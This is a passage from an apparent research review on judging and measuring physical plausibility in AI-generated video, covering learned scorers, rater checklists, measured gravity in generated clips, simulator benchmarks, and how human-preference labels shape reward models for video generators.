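The evidence on the other side is that *PHYPROBE*'s scorer agreed with 72.7% of the general preference labels in a benchmark called MonetBench. This figure includes ties, which the scorer declares when the difference between two clips' scores falls below a cut-off, and it depends somewhat on the cut-off. Of the five cut-offs tested, the one used gave the highest accuracy, and the lowest result was 69.8%. On pairs where people had a preference, the scorer reached 71.0%, slightly below the 72.2% of VisionReward, a reward model trained on preferences.

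To compare 71% accuracy with a correlation of 0.09, it helps to put them in the same unit. If two measures follow bell curves and correlate at r, the chance that they put a random pair of clips in the same order is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to 53%, barely above chance, while a correlation of about 0.6 corresponds to 71%. Several things could produce this large gap.

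The aesthetic classifier is a crude measure of what raters see because it was built for still images, and a flickering texture or a vanishing cup may not show in any single frame. Suppose its score correlates at 0.2 with the visual quality that raters respond to, and physics ratings correlate at 0.5 with it. If there is no other connection, the classifier and the physics ratings will correlate at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, close to the published 0.09. So visual quality could still have a fairly strong influence on physics ratings. The motion measure is even cruder here because it records how much moves, not how well it moves.

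MonetBench's pairs and *VIDEOPHY-2*'s clips also come from different prompts and generators, and any correlation shrinks when the clips vary less in quality.

If many faults spoil both physics and appearance, as *PHYPROBE* suggests, videos with those faults will do worse on both preference labels and physics ratings, regardless of how the aesthetic classifier scores their individual frames.

There is also the earlier worry that the scorer picked up overall quality from its training data. These include BrokenVideos, a collection in which people outlined visible errors of any kind, and the scorer's target for each of these clips depends mostly on how large the outlined area is and how near the centre of the frame. Some benchmarks let people judge motion and visual quality separately, which allows a rough test. On Liu and colleagues' preference benchmark, the scorer predicted motion labels in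 65.9% of pairs and visual-quality labels in 63.2%. A specialist in physics should be much better at motion than at looks, and this one is only slightly better. (The two kinds of label probably overlap, which would narrow the difference.)

### Three training signals

*PHYPROBE* is useful here because it separates what different labels teach. A large pretrained encoder, which stays fixed, turns a clip into a list of numbers, and a small trainable network turns those into a violation score s, where higher means worse. Training minimizes the sum of three penalties, or losses:

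L = L_rank + 10 · L_mag + 100 · L_anchor

1. **Ranking.** This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. For clips i and j, the model treats σ(s_i − s_j) as the probability that i is the more violated, and the loss grows when the label disagrees. Two real clips count as a tie, which pulls their scores together.
2. **Magnitude.** The score should also land near a target derived from a human rating. The loss grows with the square of a small miss but only in proportion to a large one, so that a few bad labels don't dominate.
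3. **Anchoring.** Real videos should score 0 and known failures should score 1. Without these fixed points, the scores could drift to any scale that preserves the order.

To set targets for the magnitude loss, *PHYPROBE* converts a rating of 5 out of 5 to a violation of 0, a 4 to 0.5, and ratings of 3, 2 and 1 to values between 0.67 and 1. It reasons that people notice only violations above some threshold, so scores below 0.5 represent faults too subtle for raters to report reliably. A ball falling under half of Earth's gravity would probably belong in that range. The scorer does give different scores there, but *PHYPROBE* acknowledges that no labels exist to check them.

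Removing only the anchoring loss lowered the scorer's accuracy at telling real from generated clips in the PhyDetEx test set from 98.9% to 68.7%. But its rank correlation with human physics ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.36 on *VIDEOPHY-2*'s clips and from 0.60 to 0.66 on those of VideoFeedback2, another set of human ratings. So anchoring mostly helps the scorer recognise real footage, and somewhat reduces its agreement with human physics ratings of generated clips.

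The scorer is also limited because it keeps only the average, spread and maximum of the encoder's frame features over time, none of which depends on the order of the frames. Unless the encoder itself combines information across frames, a clip of a ball rolling uphill would get the same score as the same clip played backward. Such a scorer could still catch a melting hand, since the defect is visible in individual frames, and it could still predict what people prefer.

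### Real footage is an easy comparison

*PHYPROBE* tests judges on four sets of pairs. Two of the sets, ImplausiBench and PhyDetEx, pair a real clip with a generated one. In ImplausiBench the generated clip starts from the real clip's first frame, while in PhyDetEx the two clips are unrelated. The other two sets pair generated clips that people rated differently for physics. The comparison below includes the automatic judge that Bansal and colleagues trained for *VIDEOPHY-2*. This judge gives whole-number scores and often gives both clips the same score, so its column counts half of the ties as correct, the rate expected from random guessing.

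| Pairs | *PHYPROBE* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | *VIDEOPHY-2*'s judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplausiBench, real and generated | 98.0% | 95.2% | about 60% |
| PhyDetEx, real and generated | 98.9% | 86.2% | about 50% |
| *VIDEOPHY-2*, both generated | 66.1% | 70.5% | about 58% |
| VideoFeedback2, both generated | 75.2% | 73.7% | about 59% |

Near-perfect accuracy on the first two rows is weak evidence that the scorer measures physics, because it can succeed by detecting any sign that a clip was generated, as *Physion-Eval*'s viewers could. Tuning needs the kind of comparison in the lower rows, where the scorer is right two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The general-purpose Gemini does about as well on those rows without any training on these labels.

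Even 66.1% may overstate how well a judge would do during tuning. *VIDEOPHY-2* has one test clip per generator for each prompt, so two clips with the same prompt always come from different generators. A judge can score well on such pairs by learning that one generator is usually worse than another. During tuning, both clips come from the same generator, so the judge can't use that shortcut.

The scorer was also less accurate when the two clips had closer ratings. It was right on 77.2% of pairs whose ratings differed by at least three points, but only about 61% of pairs that differed by one point (calculated from the published totals). Some of this drop is noise in the human ratings, since a one-point difference between averages of three raters can easily be due to chance.

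### Judges away from their own data

A judge that has learned physics from one group's labels should also predict another group's ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained their judge on about 50,000 human annotations. On new prompts, its physics scores correlated with human ratings at 0.37, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since replaced. On other groups' data, the judge's correlation fell to 0.24 for VideoFeedback2 and 0.09 for the robot videos of *WorldPhy*. The drop also occurs in the other direction. VideoScore2, a judge trained on VideoFeedback2's labels, has a rank correlation of 0.46 with VideoFeedback2's ratings and 0.20 with those from *VIDEOPHY-2*.

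*PHYPROBE* trains its scorer on labels from both VideoFeedback2 and *VIDEOPHY-2*, and the scorer does reasonably well on both benchmarks, but its accuracy on each depends on having that benchmark's labels. Retraining without VideoFeedback2's labels lowered accuracy on that benchmark's pairs from 75.2% to 58.0%, and retraining without *VIDEOPHY-2*'s labels lowered accuracy on its pairs from 66.1% to 58.3%. Accuracy on real-versus-generated pairs stayed above 92% throughout. The VideoFeedback2 test clips share every prompt and generator with the training clips, so the 75.2% doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar prompts or generators.

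A judge moved from one dataset to another therefore keeps mainly its ability to spot generated video. Its ability to compare generated clips with each other seems to depend on the particular raters, instructions and generators. Physical law doesn't change between datasets, so a judge that had learned it ought to lose less of that ability. But raters' scales and standards do change, so a judge could know some physics and still disagree with new raters about which clips deserve a 3.

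### Robot videos, with an AI writing the reasons

*WorldPhy*, from November 2026, narrows the task to robots handling objects. Its annotators gave six verdicts on physics and also judged whether the robot followed its instruction. One of the physics verdicts covers support and motion, including objects that fall too fast or too slowly.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the explanations of the marked violations. When it failed and the annotator still saw a violation, the annotator gave it a short description and a time as hints. Annotators then discarded incorrect explanations, leaving more than 12,000 verdicts with reasons. These were used to train and test a nine-billion-parameter reward model that generates a reason before each verdict. This process probably favours faults that someone can put into words, such as a cup passing through a shelf, over faults that are hard to defend, such as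 a cup falling a bit slowly.

On 1,400 verdicts held back for testing, the reward model agreed with the annotators 73.7% of the time. Answering "no violation" every time would have scored 56.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71.1% and GPT-6 Astra 66.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.1%, partly because a quarter of its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read and were counted as wrong. Among its readable answers, it agreed with the annotators about 64% of the time. GPT-6 Astra could usually explain a fault once a person had marked it, but was much worse at finding faults unaided.

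On support and motion, the dimension closest to the laboratory experiments, the trained reward model managed only 65.8%, below Gemini's 69.0%.

*WorldPhy* also asked people which clip they preferred overall in each of 50 pairs, and its reward model's total score picked the preferred clip in 39 of them, or 78%. The best older judge got 25 right, and Liu and colleagues' reward model got 22. On another 50 pairs from generators not used in training, *WorldPhy*'s model got 38 right and the best older judge got 28. With samples this small, the true rate behind the 78% could be between about 65% and 87%. The older judges may also look worse than they are, because people could answer that they had no preference, which a judge with finely graded scores will almost never predict.

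This is weaker evidence than it first seems that preferences follow physics, at least for robots, because the total includes the verdict on instructions. A clip in which the robot ignores its task will lose for reasons unrelated to physics. *WorldPhy* doesn't report how well the six physical verdicts alone predict preferences. Several of those verdicts also cover faults that anyone would call ugly, such as a rigid finger that warps.

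### Replacing the impression with a checklist

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PhyRubric*, argue that the trouble starts with asking for a single intuitive score. No rule tells a rater how many points a vanishing apple should cost, so each rater invents one. Their alternative is a checklist written for each prompt before anyone sees a clip. Each physical item describes what should happen and which visible signs count as failure, and has one of four severities. The score then follows from a formula:

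score = max(1, c − max(0, h − 1))

c is the cap set by the worst failure (1 for fatal, 2 for core, 3 for major, 4 for minor), and h is the number of failures that are major or worse. A clip without failures scores 5. Suppose the prompt describes someone turning a lamp's switch and the lamp lighting up. If the lamp stays dark, that is a core failure and the clip scores 2. If the lamp also slides across the desk by itself, that is a major failure and the score drops to 1. If the only failure is a minor one, such as the shade changing colour, the clip scores 4, which still passes.

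Under that last rule, drifting colour and texture still count as physical faults but can't fail a clip by themselves, whereas a rater using a five-point scale can mark an ugly clip as low as they like.

The checklist format also produces more consistent verdicts. An AI agent first filled in each checklist, and people then corrected it, changing 5.6% of the physical verdicts. When two people checked the same clips, they agreed on 95.3% of verdicts, but both had started from the same AI answers, which must have raised their agreement.

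Chen and colleagues get some of this steadiness by leaving out the hardest questions. Their physical items cover only the direction and order of changes, not their rate or extent, so a ball that falls too slowly would pass, as it would on most of Pothiraj and colleagues' questions. This is sensible for a test of everyday knowledge, but the checklist doesn't measure the errors of speed that people tolerate most.

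The checklist clearly improves on a single score for clips that skip the event. In 25.0% of the clips from ten generators, the event in the prompt never happened. Such clips tend to score well under older methods because nothing in them goes wrong. Scoring them the old way would have raised the average physics score of every open-source generator by 0.16 to 0.59 points. LTX-Video-2B, which skipped the event in 44.5% of its clips, would have moved above two much larger models.

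Frontier models are still far from reproducing these labels. Gemini 4 Argon's scores correlated with the human-checked ones at 0.31 for physics and 0.60 for how well clips matched their prompts. An open eight-billion-parameter judge that Chen and colleagues trained on AI-filled checklists reached 0.32 for physics and 0.61 for prompt match. The judge from *VIDEOPHY-2*, trained on people's intuitive ratings, reached 0.23 for physics. Training on checklists may therefore work better than training on intuitive ratings, though the checklist-trained judge had the advantage of training on labels made in the same way as the test labels.

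### The experiment that would separate them

All of these comparisons use clips in which physics and quality vary together, so correlations can't show which one raters respond to. Finding out requires the controlled test that *PHYPROBE* found missing, in which physics varies while quality, scene, prompt and generator stay the same.

The test could simulate a ball rolling off a table twice, once under Earth's gravity and once under half of it. Both versions would go through the same generator with the same settings so that they have the same visual style, and blurring a copy of each would give four clips. One group of raters would score the clips for physics, and another would compare them and choose which they prefer overall. If blur lowers the physics score about as much as halving gravity does, the physics scores largely measure quality. If the second group prefers the correct fall when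 both clips are equally sharp, general preferences carry some information about physics.

The generator may well alter the motion while restyling it, so the experimenter would have to measure the fall in the finished clips before showing them to raters. The blur would also need to be mild enough to leave the fall visible, because raters who can't see the motion well have good reason to be less sure of its physics.

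## Measuring generated video against physical laws and real recordings

A researcher can measure how fast a ball falls in a generated clip without asking anyone how the fall looks. Researchers can use such measurements to check raters' labels independently, at least for events that software can follow. But the measurements also have errors, and some measurements still depend on human judgment.

### Falling balls

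An object released from rest falls a height h in a time t, with h = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Solving for g gives

g = 2h/t²

so anyone who knows the height and the landing time can calculate a clip's effective gravity. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, did this for six generators. They rendered 75 scenes with a sports ball between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground, gave each generator the opening frame, and had it continue every scene four times. Software tracked the ball until it landed.

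On average, balls fell too slowly in all six generators' clips. For Wan 5B, a small open model, the average effective gravity was 1.81 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. A ball takes 0.64 seconds to fall 2 metres on Earth, but 1.49 seconds at 1.81 m/s².

A late landing could come from correct physics shown at the wrong speed or scale. Real footage played at 43% of its true speed would look the same, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues note that generators' training videos include slow motion. As with the fountain of unknown height, the clip would also be correct for a larger scene, in this case one about five times as large as the researchers intended. Prompts that stated the ball's height and diameter and the camera's position made little difference. They raised Wan 5B's average slightly and lowered the averages of the two other generators tested.

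The formula also uses only the landing time, so it gives the same result for a slow fall and a late one. A ball that hovers for 0.85 seconds and then drops correctly lands after 1.49 seconds too, though a viewer would be more likely to object to the hovering.

Slow motion does not fully explain the errors, because speeding up all of a generator's clips by one factor did not correct them. Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimated each generator's factor from 30 of the scenes and applied it to the other 45. For Wan 5B, a factor of 2.43 brought the average acceleration to 10.24 m/s², close to Earth's gravity, but individual clips then ranged from 1.76 to 49.15 m/s² because they had been slow by very different amounts.

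### Two balls in one clip

A better test drops two balls at once, from heights h₁ and h₂. Since t₁² = 2h₁/g and t₂² = 2h₂/g, dividing one by the other removes g:

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂

A ball dropped from 2 metres should take 1.41 times as long to land as one dropped from 1 metre, whether the scene is on Earth, on the Moon or in slow motion. Slow motion multiplies both fall times by the same factor, and a larger scene multiplies both heights by the same factor, so neither changes the ratios.

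Thozhiyoor and colleagues made 50 such scenes, with identical balls at the same distance from the camera. They also measured the lag, the extra time the higher ball takes to fall as far as the lower ball does before landing. The lag should be zero, and a positive value in the table means the higher ball fell too slowly. The videos run at 24 frames per second.

| Generator | Average effective gravity (m/s²) | Median (m/s²) | Range after rescaling (m/s²) | Average lag (frames) |
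|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.40 to 69.96 | −2.77 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 1.81 to 76.04 | 4.03 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.55 to 104.64 | not reported |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.26 to 29.11 | 6.71 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 1.76 to 49.15 | −4.22 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 1.75 to 321.30 | 2.22 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | 2.40 to 26.67 | −0.95 |
| Wan 14B with adapter | 5.51 | 5.63 | 2.82 to 19.08 | 0.14 |

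The two balls in a clip often fell as if under different gravities, which no choice of scale or playback speed can explain. The average lags understate this because positive and negative lags cancel, and Veo 3's lags ranged from −42 to 28 frames. Larger models were no better. Wan 14B's average gravity is higher than Wan 5B's only because of a few extreme clips, and its median is slightly lower.

The last two rows show the effect of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged model. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained it on only 100 simulated clips of a single falling ball. The adapter raised Wan 5B's average to about 65% of Earth's gravity and nearly removed the average lag, even though no training clip showed two balls. The gain was smaller on 361 real recordings of falling objects, where the average error in the object's path fell from 0.148 to 0.127.

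The generator probably already had the capacity to show faster falls, since 100 clips were enough to correct it this far. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suspect that slow-motion training footage and preference tuning that rewards appearance over dynamics both contribute to the slow falls. They didn't measure any generator before and after preference tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much raters contributed.

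Raters may well notice falls at 1.81 m/s², because they are far slower than the half-gravity falls that laboratory viewers often accepted. At 6.43 m/s², a 2-metre fall takes 0.79 seconds, and many raters would probably accept it. If so, measurement becomes more useful as generators improve and only subtler errors remain.

### Filmed experiments

A formula can be used to calculate when a ball should land, but not how a domino run should topple or where paint should smear. Researchers can film such events instead. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments to build a benchmark called Physics-IQ. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of dominoes, and in another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow. Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives a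 single frame or up to three seconds of a video, usually with a caption, and must generate the next five seconds.

To compare the generated video with the recording, software marks the pixels where something moves in each. Three of the four metrics then measure overlap, which is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where either does. The fourth compares pixel values.

| Metric | What it compares | Two real takes | VideoPoet, top scorer in early 2025 |
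|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | Where movement happens | 0.678 | 0.204 |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | Where and when | 0.535 | 0.164 |
| Weighted spatial overlap | Where and how much | 0.577 | 0.137 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Pixel values | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Motamed and colleagues recorded two takes of each experiment. Because real events vary from take to take, they scale the combined score so that a pair of real takes gets 100%. On this scale, VideoPoet scored 29.5%.

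Even two recordings of the same experiment overlap by only about half in where and when things move. The score therefore measures how closely a clip matches one recording, so a physically correct clip that unfolds differently loses points.

Motamed and colleagues also tested whether the generators with the most realistic-looking clips scored best on physics. For each scene, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, to tell the generated video from the real one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and up to 86.9% of the time for other generators. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, at 10.0%. Across the eight generators, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

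Eight generators are too few to establish that looks and physics are unrelated, though the result is often read that way. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, which rules out only a strong positive link. Sora also pulls the correlation down, and it lost points partly for cutting between shots, which is a failure to follow instructions. A language model judged realism, and its stated reasons were often wrong, so the result is weak evidence of what human raters would have found realistic.

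They also had five computer science PhD students compare pairs of clips from 25 of the experiments and choose the more physically plausible one. Each student judged 40 pairs with one real and one generated clip, and 20 pairs with clips from two different generators. All the clips had the same blur so that the students couldn't choose by sharpness. Their choices broadly agreed with the Physics-IQ rankings, especially when the two generators differed greatly in quality.

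The blur makes this a fairer test of physics than most ratings of generated clips. But tuning relies on pairs from a single generator that often differ only slightly, and agreement was weakest on such pairs. Five people who all know generative video are also a narrow sample.

### Errors in the benchmark

Developers have long since replaced the generators in that study. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark, correcting something in 57.6% of its samples, and then tested six newer generators.

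In the benchmark, 34.8% of the prompts were unclear or wrong. One described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed. In one generated clip, the ball stopped short of the duck. This was physically possible, but the benchmark counted it as an error because the ball hit the duck in the real recording. In 29.8% of the recordings, something unrelated to the experiment moved, such as a rotating piece of apparatus, and generators scored higher on the metrics for reproducing that movement.

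These corrections changed the rankings. On the original benchmark Wan 2.2 came first, P-Video fourth, Cosmos3-N fifth and Sora 2 sixth. On the corrected one Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5 take the top two places, followed by Wan 2.2, Cosmos3-N, Sora 2 and P-Video. Rädsch and colleagues summarize the change with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

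Six generators form 15 pairs. Four changed order and 11 did not, so Kendall's τ is (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47 (the published figure is 0.46). τ would be 1 if no pair had changed order and 0 if the two rankings were uncorrelated.

Better prompts helped Sora 2 most, because they stopped much of its unwanted camera movement. Removing irrelevant movement lowered every generator's score, and Wan 2.2's fell most, which suggests that some of Wan 2.2's original lead had little to do with physics. Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a commercial product's score can go out of date even without a new release.

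The measurements are still useful, but these problems make them a weaker standard for judging raters. When a rater disagreed with the original benchmark about the ball that stopped short, the rater could well have been right.

### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose a generator makes every ball fall at about three-quarters of Earth's gravity, whatever the prompt says. Someone who sees one clip may find nothing wrong. The failure shows only when a researcher requests different gravities and compares the results.

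*PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three open video generators on gravity, friction, bounciness and three other quantities. It requested a range of values for each quantity, mostly by describing the conditions in the prompt, and calculated the value each video actually showed from the path of the moving object. The same procedure had a typical error of 0.3% on simulated videos.

The generators did not detectably follow the requests. Gravity in CogVideoX's clips depended mainly on the seed, the number that fixes the random noise from which a clip starts. With one seed, effective gravity was about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5, 7, 9.8, 12 or 15. With another, it was about 7.1 every time. A viewer who had asked for Earth's gravity would have little reason to object to either. CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter both produced balls that lost almost no speed when they bounced, whatever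 bounciness the prompt requested.

The evidence is limited in places. Of the 18 combinations of generator and quantity, ten yielded no clips with motion that the software could track and fit, and only five yielded enough to estimate a response. Two of those five estimates were too imprecise to rule out that the generator followed the physical law exactly. The scenes were also bare synthetic drawings, unlike the generators' training data, and the generators were not current.

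In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address much of this with newer generators and realistic scenes of household objects. They simulated 20 kinds of interaction, such as a sliding book that tips over a can, and had ten generators continue 100 of these scenes under stated values of gravity, friction and initial speed. To recover the gravity in a generated clip, they replayed the scene in a simulator under many values of gravity and kept the value that best reproduced the clip's motion. The replay could start slightly early or late, so a brief hesitation before the fall didn't count as weak gravity.

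Estimating gravity from a video works only if the other conditions are fixed. A block sliding to rest on a level table decelerates at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A deceleration of 2 m/s² fits Earth's gravity if μ is 0.2, but it fits the Moon's equally well if μ is 1.2. To estimate gravity from such a clip, we therefore have to assume that the generator got the friction right.

The method's error for gravity was 3.6% on correct simulated videos. On generated videos, the typical error ranged from 73.5% for the best generator, MiniMax-H3, to 140.3% for the worst, even though Li and colleagues used only the clips that gave the clearest measurements. When a prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², one of MiniMax-H3's clips showed 11.8 m/s². The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 across the ten generators, compared with 0.77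 for the correct videos.

Part of this failure is a lack of movement. In clips from six of the ten generators, objects travelled on average at most 11% of the distance they should have. Pixel comparisons hide this problem because most of a scene stays still anyway. A video that just repeated the first frame beat every generator on two standard measures of visual similarity and on the average position of the objects.

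Li and colleagues also looked for conditions under which a small change reverses the outcome. In one scene, only the faster of two books tips the can onto a shelf. A generator that always shows the can tipping gets one of the two clips right, so it scores 50% if each clip counts separately and zero if both have to be right.

MiniMax-H3 got 67.0% of individual outcomes right near such reversals, but it got both outcomes right in only 23.1% of pairs. A version of Wan 2.2 did best on pairs, at 42.1%. The prompts for these results described what should happen. When prompts left that out, no generator exceeded 12%.

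Raters who judge clips one at a time, or compare two clips made from the same prompt, never see the comparison that reveals this. The checklists that some researchers use in place of ratings can also miss it, because they mostly cover whether an event happened. Of 2,385 gravity measurements with a matching check of events, 929 (39%) had a large error in gravity but the correct event, while only 48 had nearly correct gravity but the wrong event.

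### Measurements that still depend on people

The tests so far each measure a few quantities. In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to cover most of a scene with 25 physical properties, from an object's size and pose to its momentum. Specialized vision models estimate each object's depth, outline and track. Software then checks these estimates against physical laws and converts the result to a score from 1 to 5. Seventeen of the properties are scored from numbers alone, four from numbers and a language model's judgment, and four from the language model's judgment alone.

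These are the scores for six generators working from text alone, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Generator | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials, heat and light | Motion | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
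| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 27.4 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

Seedance 2.5 leads on both visual quality and mechanics, while MiniMax H3 is second on mechanics and last on visual quality. Chen and colleagues conclude from the low scores on the right of the table that generators are worse at physics than at visual quality. But they hand-set the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so a 30 for mechanics and a 68 for visual quality aren't on a common scale. The table is better for comparing generators within a column.

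Some of the measurements look doubtful. In the 12 sets of results where the generators also worked from a starting image, the scores for speed of rotation all fell between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5. Either every generator is about as bad at rotation as the scale allows, or the measurement is faulty. For velocity and acceleration, the property closest to effective gravity, all 12 scores fell between 2.90 and 3.10, so the measurement barely distinguishes the generators.

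To validate the scores, Chen and colleagues had ten trained annotators rate 375 samples, 15 for each property. The annotators' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.772 with the automatic scores. Some of that correlation comes from differences between properties, because both the ratings and the scores can be higher for displacement than for energy without matching on individual clips. Within single properties, the correlation averages about 0.64. It is highest for materials (0.867) and lowest for continuous motion (0.240) and whether objects persist (0.125). These figures are rough because each is based on 15 samples, and the confidence interval around 0.125 runs from about −0.4 to 0.6.

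For properties that both methods could score, numerical measurements of objects correlated with people's ratings at 0.84, while a language model's direct scores correlated at only 0.14. The language model gave the top score 73.7% of the time.

This validation can't show whether the measurements are right where people are wrong. Chen and colleagues use agreement with people both to check the score thresholds and to choose two settings of the tracking software. If annotators shared a tolerance for slow falls, a measurement that correctly penalized slow falls would look worse on this test. To find errors that raters share, a researcher needs a standard that doesn't depend on raters' judgments.

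### Simulators as the standard

A simulator provides a standard for judging generated video, because it records exactly where every object should be. In *Apple-π* (2026), 243 of the 400 test cases come from a simulator, and the rest are laboratory recordings and clips from physics-education channels. All the cases show spheres, cubes, cylinders or cones that fall, slide, collide or stay still. Labels in the first frame give the generator the relevant numbers, such as an object's mass or initial speed.

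Besides generating the motion, the video models had to reproduce the labels, pick out the objects, choose the right formula and predict the scene at a stated moment. A language model graded part of the work, and the simulated paths were the reference for positions and speeds. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1 overall and 0.315 on the full motion. A version of Wan 2.2 trained on visual reasoning tasks scored 0.923 for reproducing labels, such as the speed of a ball, but only 0.201 for the motion itself.

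*LikePhys* also uses a simulator, but it doesn't evaluate generated clips. It uses pairs of simulated videos that look alike except that one breaks a physical law, for example by showing a ball that bounces higher than the point it fell from. The generator tries to remove noise from both videos, and its accuracy on each gives a rough estimate of the probability it assigns to that video. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the estimate for the impossible video is at least as high as the estimate for the correct one.

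The best of the 12 generators, an early version of Hunyuan, had an error rate of 43.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. For waving cloth, some older generators scored the impossible video above the realistic one more than 80% of the time, possibly because broken motion can be simpler to predict than real motion. If so, the score partly measures simplicity. Of the four areas tested, flowing and falling liquids had the highest error rates.

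When people rated clips that the same generators made of these scenes, the two rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.44, meaning about 72% of pairs of generators came in the same order. τ was zero for waving cloth and slightly negative for falling droplets. The method also needs access to a generator's internal predictions, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial products.

### Events that resist measurement

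Tracking software needs an object with a stable outline that stays in view, but generated objects often melt, blur or vanish. People who checked the clips for Li and colleagues judged 96% of MiniMax-H3's clips measurable, but only 23% of CogVideoX-1.5's. Leaving out the unmeasurable clips inflates the score of a generator whose failures make objects untrackable. Counting them as completely wrong, as Li and colleagues do for some clips, combines errors in gravity with errors in rendering. A reward based on such measurements would have the same problem.

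Liquids, smoke and fire have no fixed outline. In *PVBench*, only a language model scores materials, heat, electric and magnetic effects, and changes such as melting. Physics-IQ includes 15 experiments with fluids, but its metrics compare areas of movement and pixel values, not physical quantities such as a liquid's speed or volume. In one experiment, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Runway Gen 3 continued the scene with a candle that appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match. A viewer would notice this immediately, but the overlap metrics would show only that the wrong pixels had changed, much as they would if a real flame had flickered differently.

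Many events also have more than one correct outcome. When a glass shatters, a recording shows only one of the ways the shards could land, and a prompt without a starting image doesn't specify where the glass stands. Two takes of each experiment give only a rough idea of the range of real outcomes, so more takes would help. Another option is to check only what all valid outcomes have in common, such as that the shards together make up one glass, but this again requires software that can follow every shard.

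The software covers rigid objects best, and people can often judge those fairly well too. For pouring water, hardly anything in these benchmarks can replace a human rater, even though viewers in the laboratory judged a fountain's speed poorly.

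## What happens to physics when models are tuned on human preferences

Developers still rely on human labels for much of their tuning because software can't yet measure many of the events people ask video generators to show. What a model can learn about physics from those labels depends first on the question raters answer.

### The questions raters answer

Liu and colleagues, whose team includes developers of the commercial generator Kling, paid annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of clips and give separate verdicts on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. The guidelines list six points under motion quality: stability between frames, agreement with physical law, graceful movement, clean edges, motion that is easy to make out, and enough movement to avoid a still scene. Annotators gave one verdict covering all six, so nobody can tell whether a clip lost because of its physics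 or its flicker. For tuning, Liu and colleagues averaged the three scores. If annotators weighted the six points equally, physics would make up one eighteenth of the reward.

At Snap, Wu and colleagues asked raters for a single overall choice between two videos, based on prompt match, visual quality and consistency over time. The criteria didn't mention physics. Two people labeled each pair, and a reviewer corrected mistakes.

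Annotators for *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), working with Tencent's Hunyuan video team, judged 250,000 clips one at a time. They gave each clip separate pass-or-fail labels for physical plausibility, deformed people or objects, and prompt match. The physics guidelines cover acceleration and inertia, falls, collisions and splashes, and the behavior of fluids and cloth. This is much closer to asking about physics, but annotators still judge whether the motion looks natural, so one who accepts a ball falling at half of Earth's gravity will pass the clip.

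Other developers seem to use similar categories. Li and colleagues report in their survey of post-training that the makers of the video generator Seedance 1.0 tuned it with human-feedback rewards for prompt match, plausible motion and visual fidelity.

### What a reward model learns from a tie

Annotators often see no difference between two clips. Liu and colleagues tested random scores on their benchmark, using the cut-off for declaring ties that gave the most agreement with annotators. The scores matched the annotators on 59% of pairs for motion quality, 47% for visual quality and 37% for prompt match. Random scores do best when every pair is called a tie, so these percentages must be roughly the shares of pairs that annotators labelled as ties. Annotators were unable to choose more often on motion than on the other two qualities. Wu and colleagues had only about 10,000 of their 30,000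 pairs left after discarding ties.

Liu and colleagues keep ties by extending the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) − ln θ)

The probability that B wins has the same form with the clips swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With θ set to 5, two clips with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time, and a clip needs a lead of 1.61 points to win half of its comparisons. This raised the reward model's accuracy on motion quality from 59.4% to 64.6%, counting ties.

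When raters miss a physical error, a reward model trained on ties learns that the error doesn't matter. For example, a ball might fall too slowly in one of two equally attractive clips. If nobody notices, raters will call the pair a tie, and training on that tie pulls the two scores together. If the developer discards the pair instead, it has no effect on the reward model.

Lian and colleagues also train on ties, but only between two clips that both passed. With Δ as the difference between the clips' scores, the loss for such a pair is

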